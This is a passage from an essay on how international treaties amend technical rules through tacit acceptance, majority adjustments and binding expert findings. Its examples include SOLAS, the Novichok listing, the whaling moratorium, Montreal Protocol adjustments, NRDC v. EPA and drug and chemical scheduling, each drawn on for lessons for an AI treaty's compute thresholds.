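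The number of differences on file is a poor measure of compliance, because a long list may only mean that a ministry reports diligently. Airservices Australia's *Differences from ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices and Procedures* (2026) lists Australia's differences annex by annex. A state that ignores a standard and files nothing has the same record as a state that obeys it. An AI treaty with a clause like Article 38 would therefore need audits or inspections to tell the two apart.

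### Why shipping gave up ratification

The main treaty on the safety of merchant ships is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, or SOLAS. Under its 1960 version, an amendment came into force only after two thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none came into force. This was mostly because governments that had voted for an amendment were slow to file their acceptances, and each new party to the treaty raised the number needed.

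In 1974 governments negotiated a new SOLAS, which included the earlier amendments that had not come into force and let future amendments to most of the technical annex take effect unless enough parties object. The Maritime Safety Committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), sitting with all the parties to SOLAS, can now adopt such an amendment by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Parties then have two years to object, unless the committee sets a different period of at least one year. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objecting parties' merchant fleets together make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it comes into force six months after the objection period ends. It does not bind a party that objected, and any other party may give notice that it needs up to an extra year to apply it.

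Under this procedure, a new safety rule took about three years to take effect after the wreck of the cruise ship *Costa Concordia*. The ship struck rocks off Italy in January 2012, before hundreds of newly boarded passengers had taken part in a safety drill. In June 2013 the committee adopted a rule requiring the drill before departure or immediately afterwards, and the rule came into force on 1 January 2015. That is slow by the standards of AI, but the 1960 procedure might never have produced a rule at all.

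The tonnage test protects the states that a rule affects most, or at least the states where shipowners register their vessels. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register over 40 per cent of world tonnage, so with one or two other large registries they could block an amendment that every other party wanted. An AI treaty could weight objections by computing power in the same way. That would probably let the United States block amendments alone, since most of the computing power for training frontier models is there.

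Opponents of a rule have good reason to fight it before adoption, because gathering enough objections afterwards is so hard. In October 2025 governments at the IMO were due to vote on a global carbon price for shipping, under a pollution treaty with a similar objection procedure. Holder reported in *'Missed opportunity'* that, after intense lobbying by the Trump administration, a slim majority voted to postpone the decision for a year. Because governments had not adopted the rule, the tacit acceptance process could not begin.

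### The chemical weapons annex and the Novichok agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a stricter version of the procedure. Its articles ban any toxic chemical meant for use as a weapon. An annex lists particular chemicals in three schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors may check. Schedule 1 has the tightest controls and covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use.

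Any party may propose a technical change to this annex. The director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, has 60 days from receipt to report on the likely consequences. The Executive Council has 90 days from receipt to recommend for or against the change. If it recommends approval and no party objects within another 90 days, the change is approved and normally takes effect 180 days after the director-general announces the approval. A single objection sends the proposal to the full conference of the parties, which decides by consensus if it can and otherwise by two thirds of those voting. One state can therefore delay a change but not veto it, and no state can opt out of the result. The nuclear test ban treaty has an almost identical procedure.

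The first change to the schedules concerned the Novichok agents, a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed from the 1970s. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the programme, published some of their structures in a memoir in 2008, but for ten years no government proposed listing them. On 4 March 2018, attackers used a Novichok agent in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. Both survived, but the same poison killed a British woman, Dawn Sturgess, that July. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

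On 16 October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these chemicals to Schedule 1. Russia soon proposed its own list. On 14 January 2019 the Executive Council recommended the three countries' proposal by consensus, but Russia objected within the 90 days, which sent the proposal to the conference. The Council had not at first supported Russia's own proposal, and Russia narrowed it. The conference approved both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020.

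Without the objection, the first proposal would have taken effect in about October 2019, so the objection delayed the change by roughly eight months. In exchange, the parties got a broader list that Russia had accepted, which is arguably better than a narrower one that Russia had opposed. The delay also did limited harm, because the articles already banned the use of Novichok agents as weapons. A compute threshold would have no general prohibition behind it unless the drafters wrote one into an article, and a limit that took effect eight months late might not cover models that developers had already trained.

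### Opt-outs and the whaling schedule

The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, signed in 1946, sets its catch limits in a schedule, which serves as an annex. The International Whaling Commission can amend the schedule by three quarters of the votes cast. The convention requires amendments to be based on scientific findings, but the Commission does not have to follow the advice of its scientific committee. A government that objects to an amendment within 90 days is not bound by it. Once one government objects, the others get extra time to do the same, so that none has to accept a limit that a competitor has just refused.

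On 23 July 1982 the Commission voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Many states without whaling fleets had joined in the preceding years and helped form the majority. The scientific committee had not recommended a ban covering every species. By the early 1990s it had developed a method for calculating safe catches, but the Commission put off using it, and the committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest in 1993. The Commission accepted the method in principle in 1994 but has still not used it to set a commercial limit. The duty to rely on science therefore did little to stop a majority with other aims from overriding the experts.

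Norway, Japan, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium. Norway never withdrew its objection, so its commercial whaling is lawful under the convention. Norway suspended the hunt in the late 1980s, resumed it in 1993, and now sets its own quotas for minke whales. Its crews kill several hundred of them in most years.

Japan withdrew its objection in the second half of the 1980s, after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. It kept whaling under permits for scientific research, which the convention lets each government issue on its own. In March 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme was not for the purposes of scientific research. In September 2018 the Commission rejected a Japanese proposal to reopen commercial whaling. Japan could not renew its objection, because the period for objecting had closed decades earlier.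 Japan left the convention on 30 June 2019 and began commercial whaling the next day.

The moratorium greatly reduced whaling, since most whaling states eventually stopped. But an opt-out appeals most to the states that a rule is meant to restrain, and governments with no whalers had no reason to use it. A compute threshold with the same clause could end up binding only countries without frontier developers. Opt-outs do less damage in aviation, because other states can refuse to recognise certificates that fall below the minimum standard. Refusing to buy an AI system from a country that had opted out would give much less protection, since a dangerous model can cause harm outside the country where it was trained.

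Opt-outs can keep a state inside a treaty. Norway opted out of the ban on commercial whaling, and it still belongs to the International Whaling Commission and takes part in its scientific work. Japan left the Commission when it had no lawful way to hunt commercially as a member. The negotiators of an AI treaty would have to guess whether exempting a state from a rule was worse than losing it as a member. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals lets a large majority tighten existing controls for every party, including those that voted against.

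### Does silence amount to consent?

Defenders of tacit acceptance argue that governments can object and rarely do, so their silence is a form of agreement. Governments already gave legal consent when they ratified the treaty, so this argument matters more for the legitimacy of new rules. But silence may not mean agreement, because a government can hardly be said to support a rule it has not noticed.

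Some governments choose to stay silent. In March 2026, before ICAO voted on the noise and CO2 limits, EU governments had the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision* (2026), which instructed them to support the amendments, to "not register any disapproval", and to notify differences if EU law later deviated. They had had the drafts since the previous July. This is consent in any ordinary sense, even though formally they only refrained from objecting.

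The EU handled other items more routinely. The ICAO Council had at least sixteen annex amendments before it at the same session. In the Council of the European Union's *EU coordination for the 237th session of the ICAO Council* (2026), officials attached the same paragraph of support to one amendment after another, and noted for several that ICAO's working paper was not yet available. They had, however, seen earlier drafts and could draw on advice from the EU's aviation safety agency. Smaller states often have no such agency. A draft resolution in the American paper of 2022 acknowledged that many member states had difficulty "keeping pace with frequent amendments". If a ministry has not read the letter, we cannot infer its view of the rule from its silence.

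The rarity of objections is also hard to interpret. No ICAO amendment appears ever to have been disapproved by a majority of states. Years of consultation may remove most of what governments dislike. States also have little reason to disapprove, because one disapproval among the 97 required achieves almost nothing, and a state that dislikes a standard can file a difference or quietly ignore it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a single objection has an immediate effect, and Russia used one when it cared about the outcome. A lack of objections is therefore better evidence of agreement when a single government's objection would have made a difference.

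The claim that silence is consent is thus strongest for governments that have the staff to assess a proposal and a realistic way to block it or opt out. When an AI treaty begins, probably only a few states would have institutes for testing frontier models. Some draft AI agreements would let a technical change stand unless states object within 90 days. That is long enough for a government that already has evaluators, but one without them might spend most of that time finding someone to explain the change. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its parties to acknowledge receipt of the Executive Council's recommendation within ten days. Drafters of an AI treaty could extend this modest safeguard by also requiring each government to name the official who reviewed the change, and by pausing the objection period if too few governments replied.

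## Majority votes that bind the states that lost

Under tacit acceptance, a government can still object to a new rule after the vote. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 does not allow such objections to adjustments, which are changes to the limits on chemicals the treaty already controls. An adjustment binds every party without ratification.

### How the parties adjust a limit

Paragraph 9 of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, the current text of the treaty's main article on controls, sets out the procedure. The secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must first make every effort to reach consensus. If that fails, they may vote, and the proposal passes only with two thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries that vote and a majority of the developed countries that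 vote. The UN then notifies governments of the result, and the adjustment takes effect six months after that notice unless the parties have chosen another date.

Suppose that 110 developing and 40 developed countries vote. The proposal needs 100 votes, including at least 21 from developed countries, so the developing countries cannot pass it alone. If 79 developing and 21 developed countries vote in favour, it passes and binds the 50 countries that voted against it.

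The first version of the rule gave more weight to large users. Under the 1987 text, the two-thirds majority had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. The parties agreed to replace this test with the double majority in 1990, when they wanted China and India to join.

Neither version would transfer easily to AI. Weighting votes by computing power, like weighting objections, would probably give the United States a veto. A double majority requires a majority in each of two groups of states. If one group were the states with leading frontier developers, it might contain only the United States and China, and each would have a veto because a majority of two requires both.

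The parties appear never to have voted on an adjustment, because they have always reached consensus. The possibility of a vote presumably helps them do so, since a state that holds out too long risks being outvoted and bound anyway. There is therefore no record of how a government behaves after being outvoted on an adjustment.

The legal steps are fairly quick. The parties adopted one set of adjustments on 7 December 1995, and most of them entered into force for all parties on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

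### Why the Kigali Amendment needed ratification

The parties cannot add a new chemical to the treaty by adjustment; they need an amendment, which requires ratification. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which industry adopted as substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. To control them, the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment by consensus in October 2016, after seven years of negotiation. It entered into force on 1 January 2019, well after it had reached the required 20 ratifications. By October 2026, 175 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified it, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The amendment does not bind the other 23 parties.

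An adjustment can tighten the limits on a chemical only for states that have already accepted those limits, so a faster cut in HFCs would not bind the 23 states either.

An AI treaty with the same division would let its parties lower a compute threshold by adjustment, but they would need an amendment to control something else, such as the computing power that companies use to run models after training. Developers can improve a model's abilities by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question, so the parties to a treaty that covered only training might soon need the slower amendment procedure.

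### What the expert panels contribute

Adjustments have to be "based on" expert assessments. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 6*, the parties must review the treaty's controls at least every four years, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene panels of experts at least a year before each review, and the panels have a year to report. The drafters required this because they were regulating before the science was settled; new data confirmed the link between the chemicals and ozone loss soon after governments signed, as Talbot recounts in *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol*.

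There are now three panels. The Scientific Assessment Panel studies the ozone layer and the amounts of controlled chemicals in the air. A second panel studies the environmental effects of ozone loss. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel looks at whether industry and farmers can do without a chemical, and at what cost. Specialist committees support this third panel, and some of their members work in the affected industries.

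The panels belong on the "advise" step of the scale, because the parties must have an assessment before they adjust a limit but don't have to follow it. Their advice still carries unusual weight. Governments arguing over a faster phase-out mostly want to know whether substitutes will be available in time, and the technology panel can answer that with evidence about particular products. An AI panel could similarly report whether developers can run a proposed safety test and how long it takes.

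The ozone panels also have information that governments do not control, because scientists can measure gases in the atmosphere. In 2025 the panels found that emissions of one gas, HFC-23, were 9.6 to 13.3 kilotonnes higher than countries' reports could explain, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). They could not identify the cause or compel any government to explain it. In November 2026 the parties responded by asking for more analysis and encouraging states to share data voluntarily, the Ozone Secretariat reported. Secret training runs leave no comparable trace in the air, so an AI panel would depend much more on inspections and disclosure.

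### The 2007 adjustment, from assessment to obligation

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) were an earlier set of substitutes, mainly for refrigeration and air conditioning. They damage the ozone layer less than the chemicals they replaced, so the parties initially gave countries decades to phase them out. By the mid-2000s, consumption in developing countries was growing quickly.

In 2006 the parties asked the technology panel to assess further ways of reducing ozone depletion, with a focus on HCFCs. Several governments, including the United States, then proposed adjustments. The proposals were due by mid-March 2007, six months before the meeting opened in Montreal on 17 September. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2007) estimates how the American proposals would change consumption and emissions. A task force of the technology panel presented its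 report at the meeting, and the parties agreed on a new schedule by consensus at the end of the week.

| Limit on HCFC consumption | Old schedule | After the 2007 adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries, cut by 2010 | 65% | 75% |
| Developed countries, end of all but servicing uses | 2020 | 2020 |
| Developing countries, freeze | 2016 | 2013 |
| Developing countries, first cut | None before the 2040 phase-out | 10% by 2015 |
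| Developing countries, end of all but servicing uses | 2040 | 2030 |

The adjustment also turned developed countries' freeze on production into a phase-out. But most of the new effort fell on developing countries, which wanted money in return. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/6*, the parties agreed that the treaty's Multilateral Fund would have "stable and sufficient" funding to meet all agreed extra costs. The cuts became part of the treaty, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex III* (2007), but the funding assurance is only in the accompanying decision. Donor governments still have to agree on the amount every three years. In November 2026 they settled on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, nearly half of it unspent money from earlier periods.

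The adjustment entered into force in May 2008, about eight months after the meeting. It bound countries internationally without needing approval from their parliaments. Since 1 January 2025 it has required each developing country to limit its HCFC consumption to 32.5 per cent of its average for 2009 and 2010.

### Who may still use methyl bromide

The parties also make many decisions that do not change the treaty's text. The best-known example concerns methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting. A 1997 adjustment required developed countries to stop producing and consuming it by 2005, except to the extent that the parties "decide to permit" for critical uses.

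The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6* defines such a use. The nominating country must determine that a lack of methyl bromide would significantly disrupt a market and that growers have no feasible alternative. Production is then allowed only if growers have taken all feasible steps to use less and existing stocks are insufficient. The technology panel reviews nominations against all these criteria except market disruption, which the parties did not ask it to assess.

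The United States made much the largest request for 2005, covering uses from tomato fields to flour mills.

| Step | Methyl bromide for the United States, 2005 (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| The US government requested | 9,921 |
| The technical committee recommended | 8,942 |
| The parties allowed, in total | 8,942 |
| Of which from new production or imports | 7,659 |
| Of which from existing stocks | 1,283 |

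The parties had influenced the experts' figure before they accepted it. In October 2003 the panel classed about 6,534 tonnes of the American request as "noted", meaning that alternatives existed but the government had given reasons why growers could not use them. The parties could not agree on exemptions that November. They told the committee to sort the "noted" requests into recommended, not recommended or unable to assess, and called an extra meeting for March. After reviewing further information from governments, the committee recommended about 5,700 of the 6,534 tonnes, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Summary of issues on the agenda* (2004). Almost two thirds of the final American recommendation therefore came from uses for which the panel had initially identified alternatives. The panel acknowledged giving that year's nominations the benefit of the doubt and promised to be stricter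 in future.

At the March meeting, the parties put off an American proposal to approve exemptions for several years at once. A British minister told Parliament the following month that methyl bromide "should not be phased back in by excessive critical uses" (Hansard (2004)). In November the parties nevertheless raised the total American exemption for 2005 to about 37 per cent of the country's 1991 level, according to *U.S. Muscles Montreal Protocol on MB Limits* (2004) by the Pesticide Action Network, a campaign group.

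Yearly review eventually reduced the exemptions. For 2025 the parties allowed 2.85 tonnes for Canadian strawberry plants and nothing for anyone else, and Canada committed not to ask again for 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*. An AI treaty that allowed exemptions from a training limit, perhaps for medical research, could likewise keep them short and make applicants prove they need them. Its first round of exemptions would need to be stricter, because a government cannot easily take back a model once a developer has released its weights.

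### NRDC v. EPA

In December 2004 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule to put the 2005 exemptions into effect. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, sued. The D.C. Circuit's judgment in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) concerns the legal force of the parties' decisions in a national court.

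NRDC argued that EPA had ignored the conditions attached to the tonnages, not that it had exceeded the tonnages themselves. EPA had allowed the full 7,659 tonnes of new production without first subtracting all existing stocks, had let non-critical users draw on those stocks, and had not rechecked whether the total was the feasible minimum. It also refused to publish the size of the stockpile while a lawsuit over disclosure was pending, although the evidence suggested that the stockpile was at least as large as the year's entire critical-use allowance. EPA replied that it had kept to the agreed amounts and that the rest of the decisions were only exhortation.

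The court first dismissed the case because it thought the risk to NRDC's members was trivial. At a rehearing it accepted that two to four of the group's nearly half a million members could be expected to develop skin cancer because of the rule, which was enough for NRDC to sue. It then ruled against NRDC on the main question. The US Clean Air Act allows exemptions only so far as they are consistent with the Protocol, but the court held that the parties' decisions were not "law" under that act.

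One reason was that the court preferred a reading of the act that avoided a constitutional problem. If the decisions were law, Congress would have handed lawmaking to an international body, or allowed it to amend a treaty without the president's signature or the Senate's consent. Judge Randolph compared the case to a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel. If delegates later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, he reasoned, nobody would think they had changed American law.

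The court also found nothing in the Protocol's wording to suggest that decisions on exemptions bind national courts. The treaty contains only an "agreement to agree" on critical uses, and in the court's view the later decisions filled gaps in the text rather than interpreting it. Finally, the parties had met again after EPA issued its rule and had neither criticised the rule nor started the treaty's non-compliance procedure. The court concluded that the decisions were political commitments for governments to enforce through negotiation.

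The judgment does not settle whether the decisions bind the United States internationally, and some lawyers argue that they do. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on an international law blog, observed that commentators were mostly interested in the constitutional point. A detail in the court's second footnote is probably more useful to people drafting treaties. In the Clean Air Act, Congress defined the Protocol to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties", and both sides in the case agreed that the exemption decisions were not adjustments. The conditions failed in court partly because the Protocol's parties had put them in an instrument that Congress had not mentioned.

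Suppose the parties to the AI treaty lower the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and an American company then trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP without inspectors. If the change is only a decision of the parties, the company can cite NRDC and will probably win. If it is an adjustment, and the national law defines the treaty to include adjustments, the government has a much better case. Any important condition, such as a duty to count computing power that a company rents, should also be in the adjusted text and use "shall", unlike the decision on the 2005 exemptions, which said that parties "should ensure" that they applied the criteria.

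Even careful wording might not be enough in the United States. The court's worry about handing lawmaking to an international body seems to apply to adjustments too, though the court did not have to decide that question. It would be safer for the national law to require a domestic agency to issue its own rule within, say, 60 days of each adjustment. The agency might be late, but the rule would come from an American authority. Tying the national law to the limits in force on a fixed date would be worse. For methyl bromide, Congress told EPA to follow the Protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998 and to be no stricter. With a clause like that, the American compute limit could stay at 10²⁶ while the United States was bound internationally to 10²⁵.

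### The argument over consent

Scholars who defend majority lawmaking point to the drawbacks of requiring every state to agree. Andrew Guzman, an American law professor, argued in *Against Consent* (2012) that international lawyers give state consent too much weight, because it lets any state refuse a rule that would leave the world as a whole better off. For example, a country that keeps producing chemicals that damage the ozone layer exposes people everywhere to more radiation, while still benefiting from other countries' restraint. Defenders can add that a state that loses one vote still gains from having the others bound, and that it agreed to the voting rule when it joined.

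The main dispute is over how much that earlier agreement justifies. In *The Legitimacy of International Governance* (1999), Daniel Bodansky distinguished general consent to a system from specific consent to each rule. He thought that general consent would carry less weight as international bodies gained authority, and that they would need other grounds for legitimacy, such as expertise or public participation.

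Critics in the United States worry more about accountability. Voters can remove a senator who approved a treaty, but they have no control over the foreign delegations that later help to change it. The D.C. Circuit cited Julian Ku, who warned that giving federal power to international organisations weakens the accountability that the Constitution is meant to secure. It also cited Edward Swaine, who argued that such transfers can serve the Constitution's aim of dispersing power.

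Defenders of binding majority votes often answer that an unhappy state can leave. Under the Montreal Protocol, withdrawal takes effect a year after notice, but an adjustment normally takes effect after six months, so a state can be bound before it can leave. This has mattered little for ozone because the limits usually start years later. A lower compute threshold in an AI agreement might apply at once, and a state that lost the vote would then have to obey it for at least some months or break the treaty.

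The defenders' case is strongest when states can foresee roughly what they may have to accept. A party to the Montreal Protocol knows which chemicals an adjustment can cover, and that at most it will have to stop using them. A compute threshold has no such limit. At 10²⁶ FLOP it restrains a handful of companies, but a series of reductions could bring in universities and eventually people with a few graphics cards, whom no parliament had in mind when it ratified the treaty. Drafters could meet much of this objection by writing a floor into an article of the treaty, for example 10²⁴ FLOP, and requiring an amendment to lower the threshold any further. But if smaller models became dangerous, the parties would again have to wait for ratification before the treaty could cover them.

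## Expert findings that limit what a political vote can decide

The Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971, which covers drugs such as LSD, amphetamines and many sedatives, gives experts more authority than the Montreal Protocol, whose parties are free to disagree with their expert panels. Under the 1971 convention, WHO's assessment of each drug is determinative on medical and scientific matters, so the political body that votes on controls has to accept that part of it.

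### How the 1971 convention divides the work

The *1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (Centre for International Law, 1971) has four schedules, which are annexed lists of drugs. The tightest controls apply to Schedule I. Article 2 sets out how the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body of 53 elected member states, decides which drugs go on the schedules.

A party or WHO starts the process by notifying the UN Secretary-General. WHO then applies two tests. The first is whether the drug can cause dependence and disturb the central nervous system, or whether its abuse and ill effects resemble those of a drug already on the schedules. The second is whether there is enough evidence that abuse of the drug is, or is likely to become, a public health and social problem that warrants international control. If the drug meets both tests, WHO sends the Commission an assessment, which also covers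 the drug's medical usefulness, and may recommend controls.

These assessments are "determinative as to medical and scientific matters", but the recommendations on controls are not. The Commission must also consider economic, social, legal and administrative factors, and it "may" add the drug to any of the four schedules or to none. Adding it requires 36 votes, two thirds of the Commission's whole membership, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

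Hexahydrocannabinol (HHC), a semi-synthetic relative of THC, the main intoxicant in cannabis, went through this procedure in 2024 and 2025. Shops in several European countries had begun selling it openly in about 2022 as a legal alternative to cannabis. WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence reviewed HHC in October 2024 and found that its effects resembled those of THC and that it had no known medical use. WHO recommended adding it to Schedule II, which already included THC. In March 2025 the Commission put HHC and five other substances under control (Drugnet Ireland, 2026). The formal steps from expert review to vote took only five months, but by then people had been buying the drug for about three years.

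A decision to add a drug takes full effect 180 days after the UN notifies governments. Within that time, a state may give notice that exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying all the controls, and must give its reasons. This opt-out is much narrower than the whaling convention's. For a drug newly added to Schedule II, the state must still license manufacturers and traders, require prescriptions, follow most of the rules on imports and exports, report statistics and punish violations. It is exempt from some other duties, such as keeping the records the convention normally requires. The International Narcotics Control Board, a panel of independent experts, can demand an explanation if an opt-out seriously endangers the convention's aims.

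An AI treaty could copy this design. A state that opted out of a lower compute threshold could allow uninspected training above it, but would still have to license the developers and report every run. Other governments would then at least know which models to worry about.

### What "determinative" leaves open

The clause limits what governments may argue more than how they may vote. A government can accept WHO's entire assessment and still vote against control because of the cost, and Article 2 does not require the Commission to give reasons. Any party may ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review a decision, but the Council is also a political body and can reverse the Commission on any grounds. WHO cannot challenge a vote that ignores its findings. Another state could take the dispute to the International Court of Justice, unless one of the states involved had exercised its right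 to join the convention without accepting the court's jurisdiction.

The text is also unclear about what happens when WHO finds no case for controlling a drug. In 2015 China proposed international controls on ketamine, an anaesthetic that some people take recreationally. WHO's experts had advised against controls because hospitals in poor countries depend on ketamine for surgery. On one reading of Article 2, the Commission can add a drug only after WHO has made the required findings. On another, the Commission can weigh the social harm for itself, because only the medical part of WHO's assessment is binding. The Commission postponed its decision and has not controlled ketamine since, so it remains unsettled which reading is correct.

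Governments continue to defend their authority over scheduling. In March 2026 Singapore reaffirmed that this authority belongs to the Commission, according to CND Blog's *Plenary* (2026), and WHO (2026) described its own recommendations as advice to the Commission. The Commission still followed that advice at the same session and put three new synthetic drugs under control (UNODC, *Three NPS placed under international control*, 2026), even though its members have become openly divided. *Progress amidst uncertainty* (2026), by IDPC, a network of groups that campaign on drug policy, describes the end of the "Vienna consensus", the Commission's tradition of deciding without a vote. But new synthetic drugs are easy cases, because no government has a large legal industry that makes them.

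### The cannabis vote of December 2020

Cannabis was a harder case and fell mainly under an older treaty, the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, which does not make WHO's assessments determinative. The same Commission votes on WHO's recommendations, but it needs only a simple majority of the members voting, and no state can opt out of the result.

The older treaty gives the experts more power in one respect. The Commission can act only in accordance with WHO's recommendation, so it may accept or reject a proposal but cannot choose a different schedule, as it can under the 1971 convention.

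WHO sent its recommendations on cannabis in January 2019. The Commission put off the vote twice and finally held it on 2 December 2020.

| WHO's recommendation | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove cannabis and its resin from Schedule IV of the 1961 convention | 27 | 25 | 1 | Adopted |
| Add THC to Schedule I of the 1961 convention, as a step towards removing it from the 1971 convention | 23 | 28 | 2 | Rejected |
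| Delete "extracts and tinctures" of cannabis as a separate entry in Schedule I | 24 | 27 | 2 | Rejected |
| Exempt cannabidiol (CBD) preparations with no more than 0.2% THC | 6 | 43 | 4 | Rejected |

Schedule IV of the 1961 convention lists drugs, such as heroin, that governments regard as especially dangerous and of little medical value. Cannabis was removed from Schedule IV but stayed in Schedule I, which also has strict controls. Proposals that depended on moving THC failed without separate votes, so when WHO compared HHC with THC four years later, THC was still in the 1971 convention.

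A clause making WHO's findings determinative might have done little to prevent the rejections. Several governments opposed the first recommendation because they feared it would suggest to the public that cannabis was harmless, and WHO's view of the drug's pharmacology would not have settled that prediction about public opinion. The voting rule mattered more. The one successful recommendation received 27 votes, nine fewer than the 1971 convention would have required.

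The CBD proposal raised both scientific and political questions. CBD does not intoxicate, and WHO wanted to make clear that products containing it were free of international control if they had no more than 0.2 per cent THC. Some governments asked where that figure came from. Scientists can measure what that amount of THC does to a person, but how much to exempt also depends on how much testing and policing a government is willing to pay for. Setting a compute threshold also raises both kinds of question, since somebody has to decide how many harmless training runs to inspect in order to catch a dangerous one.

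### Five stages under the Stockholm Convention

The Stockholm Convention of 2001 controls persistent organic pollutants, chemicals that break down slowly, build up in living things and travel far from where people use them. Governments nominate the 31 experts on its review committee, and the conference of the parties appoints them. These experts answer many more questions than WHO does, including economic ones, but none of their answers is determinative.

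Chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that farmers use on many crops, has been through the whole process since the European Union proposed listing it in 2021.

| Stage | Question | Result for chlorpyrifos |
|---|---|---|
| Screening (Annex D) | Does the chemical persist, accumulate, travel far and cause harm? | Yes, January 2022 |
| Risk profile (Annex E) | Is it likely to do enough harm far from its source to warrant global action? | Yes, October 2023 |
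| Risk management evaluation (Annex F) | Which controls would work, what are the alternatives and what would they cost? | Completed September 2024 |
| Recommendation | Should the conference list it, and with which exemptions? | Yes, with exemptions, September 2024 |
| Conference decision | Will governments list it, and on what terms? | Listed 4 May 2025, with more exemptions |

Screening is the most mechanical stage. A chemical counts as persistent, for example, if half of it remains in water after two months or in soil after six. One test for accumulation is whether the chemical's concentration in aquatic animals is more than 5,000 times that in the surrounding water. The committee still has discretion, because it can rely on other evidence when a chemical misses one of these thresholds. The UK government's *Chlorpyrifos draft risk profile* records that the committee decided at its seventeenth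 meeting that chlorpyrifos met the criteria.

For the risk profile, the committee examines how people and wildlife are exposed to the chemical and how it affects them. According to the UK government's *Chlorpyrifos RME for comments 26 Feb 2024* (2024), the committee concluded that chlorpyrifos was likely to cause significant harm to health and the environment because it travels so far. The convention's drafters also required the experts to make a policy judgement at this stage about whether the harm warrants global action, and specified that a lack of full scientific certainty should not stop a proposal.

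In the third stage the experts study costs, substitutes and effects on society, which the drug conventions leave to politicians. The committee then recommended a ban, with exemptions for use against certain pests on specific crops, ticks on cattle, and borers and termites in building foundations, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024).

The conference must take due account of such a recommendation but makes its own decision. It tries to reach consensus and, as a last resort, can decide by a three-quarters majority vote. A new listing takes effect a year after the UN's formal notice, except for states that opt out. When they join, states can also declare that new listings will bind them only if they ratify each one.

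In May 2025 the conference accepted the ban on chlorpyrifos but added exemptions for its use against locusts and leaf-cutting ants. Governments justified the exemptions by citing food security and the lack of proven alternatives in their countries. Some delegates objected that requests made at the conference escaped the committee's scrutiny, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). The committee had considered many of the requested exemptions unnecessary. At the closing session the EU urged parties to stop bringing new requests so late, though an observer recalled that the EU had asked for defence exemptions for another chemical.

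Governments have been much more willing to accept the committee's findings that a chemical is dangerous than its views on which uses people can do without. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin notes that the convention's parties take pride in never having overturned a recommendation from its experts. They have kept that record partly by negotiating exemptions, since a state that can keep using a pesticide has less reason to deny that it is harmful. As a result, a chemical can be formally banned while some of its main uses continue.

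The same conference dealt with a case in which the experts had received wrong information. The airline industry had assured the review committee that aircraft manufacturers were phasing out UV-328, a chemical that protects plastics from sunlight. Governments banned it in 2023. It then turned up in sealing tape and adhesives, at eight or nine grams per aircraft, in nearly 4,000 aircraft bound for over 60 countries. Some states opted out of the listing altogether. In 2025 the parties reopened a listing for the first time and allowed these uses until the end of 2030 at the latest, while urging one another never to reopen a listing again.

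An AI committee would depend even more on industry for its information. The treaty should let the committee correct a finding for or against an exemption if the finding relied on a company's assurance that proved false. Otherwise governments would have to choose between enforcing a mistaken rule and reopening it under pressure.

### Chrysotile asbestos and the Rotterdam Convention

The Rotterdam Convention, on trade in hazardous chemicals, places much lighter obligations on governments than the Stockholm Convention. Listing a chemical in its Annex III makes the chemical subject to a procedure called prior informed consent, not a ban. Each country receives information about the chemical's dangers and says whether it will accept imports, and exporting countries must respect the answer.

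Its Chemical Review Committee also has a narrower task, which does not include a full risk assessment. For most chemicals, the committee checks whether countries in at least two regions have banned or severely restricted the chemical for health or environmental reasons, and whether their decisions meet the convention's criteria. If so, it recommends listing. The conference of the parties can then add the chemical only by consensus.

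In February 2005, the committee recommended listing chrysotile, or white asbestos. Chrysotile causes cancer, and builders in many developing countries still use it in roofing and pipes. The conference agreed in 2006 that chrysotile met the criteria for listing. According to the Rotterdam Convention's *Chrysotile asbestos*, nine conferences considered the listing between October 2006 and May 2023 without agreeing to it. A tenth also failed to agree in May 2025. The next is tentatively due in Panama City in April 2027, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

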